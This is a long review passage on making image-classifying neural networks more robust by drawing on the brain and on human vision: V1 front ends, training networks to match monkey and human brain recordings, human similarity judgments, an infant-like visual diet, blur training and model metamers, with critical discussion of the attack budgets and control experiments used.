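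Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) is a better-known case of a biologically motivated defence that did badly on re-evaluation. This multi-resolution defence, mentioned earlier in connection with human perception, appeared highly robust under standard attacks, but its accuracy fell sharply when Zhang and colleagues adapted their attacks to it. The 2025 note on implementation errors disputes how they carried out the attack, so there is some disagreement about the size of the drop. But even that note reports successful attacks within a budget of 8/255.

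### How much depends on copying the brain

VOneNet's modest robustness to small perturbations is the best supported of these gains against attacks, but it isn't clear that the biological details produced it. Drawing the filter settings uniformly, rather than from measurements in macaques, left accuracy under attack unchanged within the margin of error. Dapello and colleagues also point out that VOneNets with and without noise predicted the responses of V1 neurons about equally well, despite a 30-point difference in accuracy under attack. A closer match to V1 therefore can't explain most of the improvement.

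Su and Kempe then replaced the V1 model with a scattering transform, a fixed set of filters derived from mathematics rather than from recordings in monkeys, followed by random noise of constant size. With a suitable amount of noise, this network scored 20.7% under PGD at 8/255, about twice the score of the network with the V1 model, and its score on clean images was only 2 points lower. It too lost its robustness when they removed the noise. Like Gabor filters, the filters in a scattering transform respond to local stripes at various scales and orientations, so the general design of V1 may still be useful even if the detailed measurements aren't. As with other noisy networks, an attack designed for this defence might lower the 20.7% score.

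*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* compared the V1 model with an even simpler change. Many convolutional networks shrink their internal maps without smoothing them first, which can turn fine detail into false patterns. The researchers added the missing smoothing to one AlexNet and the V1 model to another, and both became more robust to attack than the standard version, by similar amounts. For each network, they also generated metamers, which are images that produce the same internal activity as a given photograph but may look quite different to a person. People recognised the smoothed network's metamers much more often than those of the network with the V1 model, so the smoothed network seems to have kept more of the information that people use.

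A V1 model may do little to improve generalisation in a network trained on better images. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, the researchers thought that a network trained on blurred photographs might still lack V1's mixture of coarse and fine filters, so they gave such a network the V1 model as its first layer. This did not significantly change its performance on images with some levels of detail removed.

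## Networks trained to match brain recordings

Nobody has equations for IT like the ones behind VOneNet's model of V1. But researchers can record how IT responds to images and train a network to respond similarly, even if they don't know how the brain produces those responses. They hope the network will acquire whatever makes the brain robust.

This training also works as an experiment. If training networks to match brain activity makes them more robust, and training them to match meaningless targets doesn't, then some information in the recordings must cause the improvement.

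### Adding a second term to the loss

The basic recipe has two terms:

total loss = task loss + λ × mismatch

The task loss penalises wrong labels, as in ordinary training. The mismatch measures how much the activity in one of the network's layers differs from the brain's responses to the same images. The researchers choose λ, the weight given to the mismatch. If λ is zero, the recordings have no effect. After training, the network labels images without using the recordings.

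Researchers can record an animal's or a person's responses to only a few thousand images, while ImageNet has about a million. Some researchers compute the task loss on the large collection and the mismatch with the recordings on the small one. Others first train a separate model to predict how a brain area would respond to any image, and use its predictions as the target. The network then learns to match those predictions, including their errors.

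Matching a network to a recording is also difficult because the recording might cover a hundred sites while a layer has thousands of units, and no site corresponds to any particular unit. Researchers therefore often compare which images produce similar responses in each system. If the recorded sites respond similarly to two photographs of dogs and differently to a teapot, the network's units should do the same.

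Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures this. For each site, the researchers subtract its average response across the images. For each pair of images i and j, they multiply the site's two remaining values and add up the products over all sites. The total, Lᵢⱼ, is positive if the two images produce similar patterns of activity and negative if they produce opposite ones. The same steps for the units in the network give Kᵢⱼ. Then

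CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ² )

CKA is 1 if the two systems arrange the images in the same way and 0 if the arrangements have nothing in common, so 1 − CKA can measure the mismatch.

Suppose a single site records 6 spikes for one dog, 6 for another dog and 3 for a teapot. Subtracting the average of 5 leaves 1, 1 and −2. A single unit in the network outputs 4, 1 and 4 for the same three, and subtracting its average of 3 leaves 1, −2 and 1.

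| Pair of images | Recorded site (L) | Network unit (K) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dog with itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second dog with itself | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Teapot with itself | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| First dog and second dog | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| First dog and teapot | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Second dog and teapot | −2 | −2 | 4 |

The site responds similarly to the two dogs, while the unit responds similarly to the first dog and the teapot. The sum counts each of the last three rows twice because it includes both orders of the pair, so the products add up to 9. The squares add up to 36 for both the site and the unit, so CKA is 9/36 = 0.25. If training changed the unit's outputs to 8, 8 and 2, CKA would rise to 1. The outputs would still differ from the spike counts, but the pattern of similarities among the three images would be the same for the unit and the site.

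### Recordings from V1 in mice and monkeys

*Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) describes *Learning from brains how to regularize machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019) as one of the first tests of this idea. Li, Brendel and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used a predictor to supply the responses of mouse V1. They measured the mismatch as the average squared difference between two similarity matrices, one for the brain and one for the network. Each entry was the cosine similarity between the responses to two images, which depends on the pattern of activity and not on its overall strength (*Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*). The trained network was more robust to random noise and adversarial attacks.

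In 2021, Safarani, Nix and colleagues used recordings from monkey V1 in *Towards robust vision by multitask learning on monkey visual cortex*. They trained VGG-19, another convolutional network, on Tiny ImageNet. Jain and colleagues report that it became more robust to 9 of 14 corruptions, and that the improvement grew steadily with more neural data.

Federer, Xu and colleagues (2020) also trained a network to match recordings from monkey V1. It became more accurate on ordinary images and coped better with wrong labels in its training data. But the benefits were about as large when the researchers replaced the recordings with random numbers that had similar statistics, or paired each recording with the wrong image. The network can't have learned anything about vision from those targets, so the extra training objective probably just acted as a regulariser, a constraint that stops a network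 from fitting its training data too closely.

This doesn't show that the mouse result has the same cause, since Federer, Xu and colleagues measured different things. But it means that anyone who claims a benefit from brain data needs two controls. The first uses random targets to check whether any second loss term would help. The second uses shuffled targets, which are real responses assigned to the wrong images. Shuffling keeps the range of the responses and the correlations between neurons, and removes only the information about which image produced which response.

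### Recordings from monkey IT

Neural activity in IT predicts very accurately which objects a primate will recognise, so IT seems a better place than V1 to look for the source of human robustness. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) recorded from IT in six macaques. They started with CORnet-S, the brain-inspired model with recurrent connections, which had already been trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They then trained all of its layers further to make its late layers match IT more closely, as measured by CKA.

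Dapello and colleagues varied the training conditions to produce networks that resembled IT to different degrees. They measured the resemblance on monkeys whose recordings they had not used in training, and on two sets of images with different statistics. Testing on other monkeys matters because a network could otherwise have scored well by learning the peculiarities of one animal or one set of electrodes. Networks that were more like IT also made decisions more like people's and were more robust to attack.

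The attacks were very weak, though. Dapello and colleagues plot accuracy under PGD at an l∞ budget of 1/1020, a sixteenth of the usual 4/255. Attacks this small can still fool a standard network, but, as with VOneNet, resisting them is little evidence of robustness at larger budgets.

The small budget may also explain how training on IT can make a network more robust even though IT sites are themselves sensitive to small perturbations. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, an l∞ budget of 1/1020 permits an l2 change of at most about 0.38. The experiments that found IT sites to be sensitive used l2 budgets from 1 to 10. A network could therefore be more stable than a standard one at 0.38 and still be as easily disturbed as IT at larger budgets.

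Dapello and colleagues also report that the improvements carried over to images with different statistics but not to object categories missing from the IT recordings, a limit that matters more for practical use. Jain and colleagues describe those recordings as responses to artificially generated pictures of single objects from ten categories, such as bears, elephants and faces. The network seems to have learned how IT represents particular categories rather than a general principle of robust vision, which should have helped with other objects too. Getting the same protection for a thousand categories might require recordings that cover all of them, and Dapello and colleagues call for larger neural datasets.

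### Seven areas of the human brain

Electrodes in a few monkeys sample a small part of one brain area at a time. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity across the whole human brain, but each measurement combines the activity of many neurons. *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses fMRI data to compare areas along the ventral stream, with a method called neural guidance.

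The data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, recorded while people in a powerful scanner looked at a large collection of photographs. The researchers chose seven areas: V1, V2, V4 and four later ones, of which VO and PHC lie on the underside of the brain and LO and TO on its side. For each area, they trained a predictor of its responses, then used the predictor's estimates to guide a separate ResNet-18 as it learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Each network had two outputs, one for labels and one for matching those estimates.

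Every guided network was more robust to PGD than the networks trained without brain data, and the later areas generally helped more. The networks guided by V1 and V2 were about equally robust. Robustness was higher with V4, higher still with LO, VO and PHC, and highest with TO. The order was the same under several other attacks, including AutoAttack, and on CIFAR-100, although the improvements there were smaller.

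The researchers then froze the guided networks and fed their internal activity into a separate model that writes captions for photographs. Under attack, the networks kept the same order of robustness on this task. Only the captioning model had learned the new task, so the extra stability must come from how the guided networks represent images, and not just from the final step that assigns labels.

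These results are more convincing in two respects than most of those for front ends modelled on the retina and V1. First, Shao and colleagues' 2026 follow-up tested perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 7/255, and the guided networks clearly differed from the controls at the usual 4/255. Second, the guided network is an ordinary ResNet-18 when it classifies an image, with no added noise or unusual filter, so there is less reason to suspect gradient masking. AutoAttack would probably have exposed the more common forms of masking.

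The size of the benefit is harder to judge. The 2024 study divides each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean images. A network that falls from 80% to 20% scores 0.25 on this measure, while one that falls from 60% to 18% scores 0.30, even though it gets fewer images right. The follow-up uses accuracy itself and finds the same order of brain areas, so the division can't have produced that order. But the follow-up reports the guided networks' robustness as an improvement over the baseline, on only 50 ImageNet categories, and includes no robustly trained network, so it doesn't show how neural guidance compares with adversarial training.

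### What the controls rule out

Shao and colleagues trained four networks for comparison. One had no second loss term, another used a predictor with random weights, and the last two used the trained V1 and TO predictors but gave them the wrong images. All four were about equally vulnerable. Neural guidance therefore helps only when the target contains information about the image the network is classifying. The benefit doesn't come from having a second task or from the general statistics of brain activity.

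The controls don't show that this information has to come from a brain. A predictor trained on fMRI data provides a rich description of each photograph, including which other photographs it resembles, while a label gives only the category. A network might benefit as much from matching another good source of similarities, such as a second network trained on far more images. Testing this would require a control whose targets are informative about the image but don't come from brain data.

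The rise from V1 to TO also has more than one explanation. Many neuroscientists think that changes in an object's position, size or lighting affect its representation less at each successive stage of the ventral stream. If so, a network should gain more from matching TO than from matching V1, which is how Shao and colleagues interpret their results.

However, the guidance always acted on the network's second-to-last layer, whichever brain area supplied it. This layer is a better match for TO than for V1, because it has to separate categories and V1 mostly represents local edges. The V1 target may have helped least because it conflicted with the task. Similarly, Federer, Xu and colleagues found that V1 data helped when they applied it to an early layer but made the network worse than the baseline when they applied it to middle or late layers. A fairer comparison would match each brain area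 to the layer that resembles it most.

Some independent evidence suggests that later areas are more stable. Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues (2026), in *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*, scanned ten people as they looked at photographs of objects with noise added, and trained a classifier to identify the photograph from each person's brain activity. Halving the classifier's accuracy took about eight times as much noise power in the later ventral stream as in V1. The noise was random, so the result supports the idea that stability increases but doesn't show that later areas resist perturbations designed to disturb them.

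### Several monkey areas at once

Matching a network to several brain areas might work better than matching it to one, if each area contributes something. Jain and colleagues tested this with CORnet-Z, a small network with layers named after V1, V2, V4 and IT. They matched three of these layers to recordings from the corresponding areas in macaques: 166 neurons in V1, 88 sites in V4 and 168 sites in IT. They also trained the network to classify CIFAR-100 images, and tested it on 19 types of corruption at five strengths. They didn't test adversarial attacks, so their results only cover generalisation.

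They also compared three ways of measuring the mismatch. All three first use small trained networks to reduce the network's activity and the recordings to ten numbers each. DCCA rewards correlation between the two sets of numbers. VICReg makes the two sets as close as possible for each image, while keeping the numbers varied across images and uncorrelated with one another. InfoNCE rewards the network if its activity for an image is closer to the recording for that image than to those for other images.

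The researchers trained each version ten times from different random starting points and compared it with a baseline trained from the same starting points without brain data. The table gives the results of matching all three areas at once.

| Measure | Corruptions with a reliable improvement over the baseline | Effect of shuffling the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| DCCA | None | Much worse on all 19 |
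| VICReg | 4 (contrast, saturation, fog, frost) | Significantly different on 9 |
| InfoNCE | 1 (contrast) | No effect |

(The paper's abstract credits InfoNCE with two corruptions, but the results list only contrast.)

The DCCA row shows why researchers need an ordinary baseline as well as a shuffled control. Training with real recordings gave much better results than training with shuffled ones, but not reliably better results than training without any recordings. The difference arose because the shuffled recordings did harm, so it is not strong evidence that brain data helps. With VICReg, the network trained with real recordings did better than both the baseline and the shuffled version on contrast, fog and frost. These are the most convincing results in the study.

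These results are still limited. A difference that is consistent across ten runs can still be small, and the network classified only about 45% of clean images correctly. The study also doesn't show that matching three areas is better than matching one. Jain and colleagues made that comparison only with DCCA, and the only reliable improvements came from matching IT alone, on pixelated and heavily compressed images. They suggest that DCCA may have failed because the network was so small and the images so simple.

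Matching brain data also slowed training. One pass through the training data took 14 seconds for the baseline, 49 seconds when matching one area and 77 seconds when matching three, which is up to five and a half times as long. This slowdown, together with the work of collecting the recordings, makes brain data less promising as a faster and easier alternative to adversarial training.

### Does the brain teach networks to ignore fine detail?

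The best-developed explanation for the gains against attacks is that matching brain activity makes a network rely more on low spatial frequencies. Any image is a sum of striped patterns, and a pattern's spatial frequency is the number of light and dark cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies carry the coarse layout of a scene, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Standard networks use a lot of fine detail, which an attacker can alter without anyone noticing. If the shift to low frequencies is all that matching brain activity achieves, engineers could get the same benefit more simply, for example by blurring images. Shao and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks matched to the brain did rely more on low frequencies, and that a fixed blurring layer could make a network more robust.

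A rival explanation is that robustness comes from relying on a narrow band in the middle of the frequency range. People recognise letters and objects mainly from a band about 1.5 octaves wide (an octave is a doubling of frequency), often called the human channel. Noise within this band makes objects much harder to recognise, while noise outside it has little effect. Subramanian and colleagues report that standard networks typically use a band of about four octaves, and that this greater width is associated with greater vulnerability to attack. They suggest that human vision gives up some information in exchange for robustness.

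Shao and colleagues tested both explanations in 2026. They first attacked the seven guided networks and three of the controls with PGD at 4/255, and measured how the power of the successful perturbations was spread across frequencies. PGD limits the size of the perturbation, so the power should be concentrated at the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive.

Networks were more robust when more of the perturbations' power lay between 28 and 56 cycles per image. In an image 224 pixels wide, these are stripes that repeat every four to eight pixels. The rank correlation was 0.98. Ten networks are a small sample, but they came in nearly the same order on both measures. The correlation was 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image and −0.81 for the finest detail, above 56 cycles.

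To find out whether these shifts cause robustness, the researchers trained new networks without brain data and tried to produce the same shifts directly. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they left one band of frequencies intact and moved the stripes in all the other bands to random positions. This destroys the edges and shapes that those bands carry without changing how strong each frequency is. The new networks became more sensitive to the intact bands.

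Emphasising the middle band made the networks less robust than the baseline, and stronger emphasis reduced robustness further. Emphasising low frequencies improved robustness slightly or not at all, even though it changed the networks' sensitivity far more than neural guidance had. Emphasising both bands produced a sensitivity profile closer to that of the guided networks, but again made the networks less robust than the baseline. Most of these networks were also no more similar to the brain than the baseline. If neural guidance worked mainly by shifting frequency sensitivity, a larger shift towards low frequencies should have improved robustness at least as much.

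The result for the middle band is a little unclear. With the settings Shao and colleagues report, their filter is centred at 2^4.5, or about 23 cycles per image, and falls to half strength at 16 and 32. The centre is close to the 19 cycles that Subramanian and colleagues found most important in people, but the filter overlaps only slightly with the band from 28 to 56 cycles, where the correlation was 0.98. Emphasising that band instead might have had a different effect.

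Teaching a network to favour coarse information through its training images does not reproduce the benefit of brain data. This excludes the simplest version of the low-frequency explanation, at least for this kind of network and training. The shift may still contribute something, or it may help only when built into the network's structure, as Shao and colleagues acknowledge. The earlier results with a fixed blurring layer are hard to interpret, because such a layer also changes the gradients that a white-box attack uses. If a network trained on brain data still became robust when its frequency profile was kept from shifting, the shift would be a side effect, but nobody has yet tried this experiment.

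### Why it works is still unknown

The monkeys and people in these recordings saw ordinary photographs or pictures of objects, not adversarial images. The mismatch term therefore never directly penalises a network for reacting to a small perturbation. Any protection against attacks has to be an indirect result of matching responses to images that differ in obvious ways.

Shao and colleagues think a network's robustness depends on how it arranges categories. Different pictures of dogs produce different patterns of activity, which together form a region in the space of possible patterns. If the region for dogs is compact and far from the region for cats, an attacker has to change the activity a lot to move an image from one to the other. The researchers report that the guided networks have more compact regions that are easier to separate. On this account, a preference for coarse information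 results from this arrangement, because coarse shape varies less than fine texture between pictures of the same object.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it so far is correlational, as it was for the frequency explanation before anyone tested it. Compact regions accompany robustness in the guided networks, as the middle band did. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work that goes further, in which giving networks only the coarse features of the human arrangement was enough to produce a similar pattern of robustness. If that holds up, most of the detail in the recordings is unnecessary, and researchers may be able to get the useful information by asking people which objects look alike.

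## Networks trained on infant-like vision or human judgments

People's judgments about which objects look alike can supply a second training objective, just as brain recordings do, and are much easier to collect. Some researchers instead keep the ordinary objective and alter the photographs, so that the network trains first on blurry, faint and nearly colourless images like those a newborn sees.

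### Similarity choices

A common task shows a person three images and asks for the odd one out. Someone who rejects the teapot from a set of two dogs and a teapot has judged the dogs to be the most similar pair. To train a network on such choices, researchers compute a similarity s for each pair of images from the network's internal activity, and convert the three similarities into probabilities:

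P(k is the odd one out) = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [ exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ) ]

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the person's choice. Suppose the network gives a similarity of 2 between the two dogs and 1 between each dog and the teapot. The probability of choosing the teapot is then 0.58 and the loss is 0.55. If training raises the dogs' similarity to 4, the probability becomes 0.91 and the loss falls to 0.09.

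People can judge only a tiny fraction of the possible triplets in a large collection. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a teacher network to imitate human choices, then adjusted other pretrained networks to match it. This moved similar things closer together in the networks' representations and dissimilar things further apart, following the way people group categories into broader ones. The adjusted networks agreed much better with human judgments, learned better from a few examples, and performed better on images unlike their training data.

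These gains in generalisation do not necessarily bring resistance to adversarial attacks. The teacher also passes on what it learned before it was trained on human choices, so attributing the gains to those choices requires a comparison with a teacher that was never trained on them. The studies of brain recordings needed shuffled targets as a control for a similar reason.

### Maps of what people use

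Two systems can give the same label for different reasons, so other researchers collect data on which parts of an image people rely on. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used such data to compare 84 networks with people. The networks that classified ImageNet photographs most accurately were less like people in the features they used.

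Fel and colleagues' remedy is the neural harmonizer, which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes as a module that researchers can add to the training of any network. It uses maps from ClickMe, a game in which people mark the parts of a photograph that help most in recognising the object. The network's own map comes from the gradient of its output with respect to the pixels, so a pixel counts as important if a slight change to it would change the output a lot. As in training on brain recordings, the researchers add a mismatch term to the task loss. In simplified form, the mismatch is

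‖ network's map − human map ‖²

after rescaling both maps to make them comparable. If people mark a dog's head and the network relies on the grass behind it, the mismatch is large even when the label is right.

Fel and colleagues report that the harmonizer made networks more accurate and more like people. But their accuracy figures are for ordinary ImageNet classification, so they aren't evidence of better generalisation to unusual images.

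Linsley and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial alignment*, applied the same idea to attacks, asking how large a perturbation must be to fool a network and whether it alters features that people use. More accurate networks required larger perturbations, but these overlapped less with the features people use. Harmonised networks required large perturbations that aligned well with those features. An attack that alters a dog's face is more likely to be noticed than one that alters the grass around it.

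However, the harmonizer directly reshapes a gradient closely related to the one a white-box attacker follows. If attacks then need larger perturbations to succeed, gradient masking could be part of the reason, so the result needs the same checks as results from the front ends modelled on the retina and V1.

### The developmental visual diet

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, changed the training images to mimic how human vision develops. They collected decades of measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and fitted smooth curves to acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity. During training, they gave the network a simulated age and degraded every photograph to match vision at that age. They ran all the tests on images without this degradation.

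For acuity, they blur the image with a Gaussian filter of width

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · x)

where w is the width of the image in pixels and x is the acuity as a fraction. Someone with 20/600 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see detail that a typical adult sees from 600. For an image 224 pixels wide, σ is about 9 pixels at 20/600 and 0.3 pixels at 20/20. For colour, they mix the photograph with a greyscale copy, and the share of colour grows with age.

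The treatment of contrast is less familiar. The researchers split the image into striped patterns of different spatial frequencies and delete every pattern whose power is below a threshold:

T = P · β(1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the power of the strongest pattern, and C is the contrast sensitivity at an age of t months, scaled to run from 0 to 1. β sets the threshold at birth, and λ affects how quickly it falls. In the version that Lu and colleagues used most, β is 0.0001 and λ is 150. When C is close to 0, this step removes any pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power. The threshold falls to zero as C approaches 1. The step removes weak patterns even if they are coarse enough to survive blurring, which removes fine detail regardless of its strength. The image that remains is mostly the large, high-contrast structure of the scene.

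The human measurements fix the shapes of the curves, while β, λ and the number of simulated months per pass through the training data determine how much degraded input the network sees. Lu and colleagues tried combinations of these settings on a small dataset and kept three: one that favoured accuracy, one that favoured shape bias, and a compromise. They then used the same settings on larger datasets without further tuning, so the results are less likely to depend on a lucky choice.

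### Shape, and which part of the diet produces it

On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had a shape bias of 0.34 and labelled 63.0% of images correctly. The version of the diet that favoured accuracy raised the shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. The version that favoured shape reached a shape bias of 0.90, close to the adult score of about 0.96. A compromise between the two reached 0.83 but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy.

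Burgert and colleagues found faults in the cue-conflict test, so a second test, IllusionBench, is more informative. Its images show scenes whose parts form a larger shape, such as a village laid out as a cat. The shape-favouring network named the hidden shape in 36.2% of the images, compared with 8.7% for the ordinary network and 17.1% for the best vision transformer. A network trained on restyled photographs scored 14.3%, despite its strong shape bias on the cue-conflict test.

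Lu and colleagues also report beating three chatbots, the best of which was Gemini 2.0 Flash at 21.2%. They say they told the chatbots to look for the shape, but the prompt they print asks only for one of the thousand ImageNet labels. All three chatbots are now old, so the comparison is a poor guide to how current ones would do with a clearer prompt.

To test which part of the diet matters, the researchers trained the compromise version with every combination of acuity, contrast and colour. With all three, the shape bias in this experiment was 0.85. Contrast alone gave 0.73, acuity alone gave 0.41, and acuity with colour gave 0.44. Contrast also improved robustness to corruptions and attacks the most, while acuity and colour helped mainly with blur and JPEG compression. Each result comes from a single training run, but the gap between 0.73 and 0.41 is large. It is also surprising, because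 earlier work on infant vision in networks had concentrated on blur.

### Corruptions and attacks

Lu and colleagues tested the compromise version on 16 types of image corruption at five strengths. At high strengths, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on defects such as pixelation and compression. The ordinary network's training already included random blurring and conversion to greyscale, so it was not an especially weak baseline.

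Accuracy rose from 11% to 39% under PGD and from 17% to 40% under the one-step fast gradient sign method. These gains are much less impressive than they first appear, because the largest budget in both tests was 0.001, practically the same as the tiny one that Dapello and colleagues used on networks trained to match monkey IT.

Lu and colleagues also report that the diet protects better than adversarial training against "black-box attacks". These were Gaussian, uniform and impulse noise, so the comparison measures robustness to corruptions, where adversarial training was already known to be weak. The adversarially trained networks performed well against the white-box attacks. The diet took less than a quarter of the computing time of adversarial training, which makes it an attractive way to improve generalisation, but the tests give no reason to expect it to protect against attacks of the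 usual size, 4/255.

### Blur throughout training

Infants grow out of blurry vision, but adults still see a lot of blur away from the centre of gaze and in objects nearer or further than the point of focus. Jang and Tong (2024) asked in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* whether networks are fragile because nearly all their training photographs are sharp.

They trained eight convolutional networks in three ways. Standard training used only clear photographs. In weak-blur training, 69% of the photographs were clear and most of the others were slightly blurred, in proportions estimated from measurements of people walking about, making a sandwich or ordering coffee. Strong-blur training used clear photographs and four levels of blur, up to a σ of 8 pixels, in equal proportions throughout.

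Blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of 19 corruptions. The networks trained with strong blur did much better on four kinds of pixel noise that they had not seen in training, but did not improve on low contrast, fog, frost or snow. They classified cue-conflict images by shape more than 60% of the time, well below the rate for people. They also predicted the responses of monkey neurons in V1 and V2 better than the standard networks did, but not in V4 or IT.

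The gains against attacks were small. Under PGD, strong blur raised average accuracy from 13.6% to 19.6% with an l∞ budget of 0.001, and from 4.5% to 12.0% with an l2 budget of 1. Jang and Tong attribute the networks' greater robustness partly to a shift towards low spatial frequencies. A small gain against attacks fits Shao and colleagues' experiments, in which pushing networks towards low frequencies did little for adversarial robustness.

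Tong and Jang (2026), in *Ecological Vision Hypothesis*, propose that people acquire robust vision by learning from the difficult conditions they often meet, and that networks trained on similar conditions should become more robust and more like people. They emphasise blur because it is so common. They also conjecture that networks need information about three-dimensional scenes and shapes.

Training on blurred images can make networks somewhat more robust. It is harder to establish whether people become robust through similar experience. Jang and Tong's training experiment fits that hypothesis, because practice with noise improved people's recognition of new pictures. But the blur-trained networks failed on fog and snow, so blur alone can't explain human robustness, and an account that added a new kind of experience for every remaining weakness would be hard to refute.

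### Does the order matter?

The developmental diet and blur training both use poor-quality images, but the developmental diet starts with them and improves the quality, while blur training mixes good and poor images throughout. If the order is what matters, mixing should work less well.

For recognising blurred objects, the evidence favours training on a mix of blurred and sharp images over moving gradually from blurred to sharp. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, the researchers trained AlexNet on about 40,000 photographs in 16 categories. For one version, they started with a blur of 4 pixels and reduced it in steps, using only sharp images for the last 20 of 60 training passes. This version recognised blurred objects barely better than a network trained only on sharp images. Another version was trained with half its images blurred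 throughout, and its tolerance of blur was similar to people's. Each result is an average over eight training runs.

In earlier work, Jang and Tong also found that networks trained on images that went from blurry to clear could recognise blurred objects at first, but quickly lost the ability as they learned to use fine detail. A blurry start did help in an earlier experiment with faces, so whether it helps may depend on the task.

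The best evidence that order matters comes from Lu and colleagues, who compared a network trained on the human sequence of acuity, contrast and colour with one trained on the same levels in random order. The network trained in the human order had a clearly higher shape bias from a simulated age of about 20 months onwards, and this held over three training runs. This doesn't contradict the findings about blur, because the experiment measured shape bias, not accuracy on degraded images. The human sequence could leave a lasting preference for shape even if the network loses the ability to recognise objects in blurred photographs.

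It is unclear why the full diet also improved accuracy on blurred images when simpler blurry-to-clear sequences did not. One possible reason is that contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than acuity, so the network trains on degraded images for longer. Another is that its training included occasional random blur at every age, which may have prevented forgetting. Lu and colleagues removed that random blur in one control and found a similar shape bias, but did not report the control's accuracy on corrupted images.

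A more recent curriculum has the same ambiguity. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained networks without labels on videos of objects, which changed from greyscale to colour and from blurred to sharp as training progressed. The networks also learned to represent neighbouring frames similarly, which imitates the continuity of what an infant sees. In the version meant for practical use, the infant phase takes up the first 30% of training, and standard training follows. Cai and colleagues report that this version gives better recognition than standard training on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of image. But the standard methods they used normally include random blurring and loss of colour, so the network is probably still trained on degraded images after the infant phase. They also chose the 30% by searching for the value that performed best, not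 from data on infants.

Evidence from people is also inconclusive. Lu and colleagues point to children born with cataracts, who can have lasting trouble perceiving the arrangement of facial features even after surgery. These children missed the blurry stage, but they also missed months of all patterned vision, so their difficulties can't show that the order in which vision improves is responsible.

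### How much comes from biology

Engineers routinely use data augmentation, which means altering training images without changing the labels, for example by cropping or recolouring them. Blur training is clearly a form of data augmentation. The developmental diet technically is too, since it is a program that processes images before the network sees them. A sceptic could say that biology happened to suggest some useful augmentations and contributed nothing else.

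Much of the evidence fits this view. Blur training helped most with blur and with damage to fine detail, as expected if networks mainly learn to cope with distortions related to those they are trained on. It also made vision transformers more robust, even though their design draws little on the visual cortex. The exact details of the human measurements seem to matter little. When Lu and colleagues replaced their single contrast curve with a fuller model of how infants' sensitivity varies across spatial frequencies, the results were largely the same. Dapello and colleagues similarly found that VOneNet's filters worked just as well when they were not based on the macaque data.

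Two results are harder to explain as effects of image augmentation alone. The shuffled network received the same augmentations as the chronological one but developed a weaker shape bias, so the timing contributed to that bias. Restyling photographs, an augmentation designed to discourage reliance on texture, also helped networks find hidden shapes much less than the visual diet did. The augmentation explanation doesn't apply to training on human similarity choices or importance maps, which change what the network has to learn but not the images.

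A fairer test of the diet would compare the human curves with invented curves that remove as much from the images over the same number of training passes. If both produced equally robust networks, the infant data would have mattered only as the source of the idea to delete faint patterns early in training.

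## Whether adversarial training makes networks more like the brain

Adversarial training uses no brain recordings, human judgments or other information from biology. Yet robustly trained networks have worked better than standard ones for changing what people see in a photograph and for controlling neurons in monkey IT. Several groups have therefore tested whether adversarial training makes a network process its input more like a brain does.

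### Images that differ for people but not for a network

Adversarial examples exploit a network's excess sensitivity, but a network can also be too insensitive. Suppose one stage of a network outputs only the sum of two pixel values. It outputs 8 for the values 3 and 5, and also for 8 and 0, so no later stage can distinguish the two pairs.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues looked for this kind of insensitivity. They take a photograph x, choose a stage of the network, and start from an image of random noise, x′. Keeping the weights fixed, they adjust x′ by gradient descent to reduce

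‖a(x′) − a(x)‖

where a is the list of activities at the chosen stage. (They also rescale this distance.) The finished image is a model metamer of the photograph. Because the network passes information only forwards, every later stage also responds to the two images in nearly the same way, and the network gives them the same label. If the network discards only information that people don't need for recognition, people should recognise a metamer of a dog as a dog.

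The researchers asked people to sort metamers into 16 categories. They tested ten standard networks, five of them trained on especially large datasets. Metamers from the early stages mostly resembled the original photographs, and people recognised them. Many metamers from the last stages looked like noise, and people did little better than the 6% expected from guessing. Neither training networks without labels nor training them on restyled photographs solved the problem.

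People recognised metamers from all five adversarially trained networks significantly more often than those from standard networks. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Feather and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks that recognise spoken words. Adversarial training was not guaranteed to help, because it only penalises a network for being too sensitive, while metamers test whether the network is too insensitive.

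Even so, people recognised late-stage metamers from robustly trained networks less often than ordinary photographs. Choosing from only 16 categories also makes the metamers seem more recognisable than they are, since people can sometimes pick the right category for a badly distorted image. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Something about the training procedure seems to help, but more robustness doesn't reliably help further.

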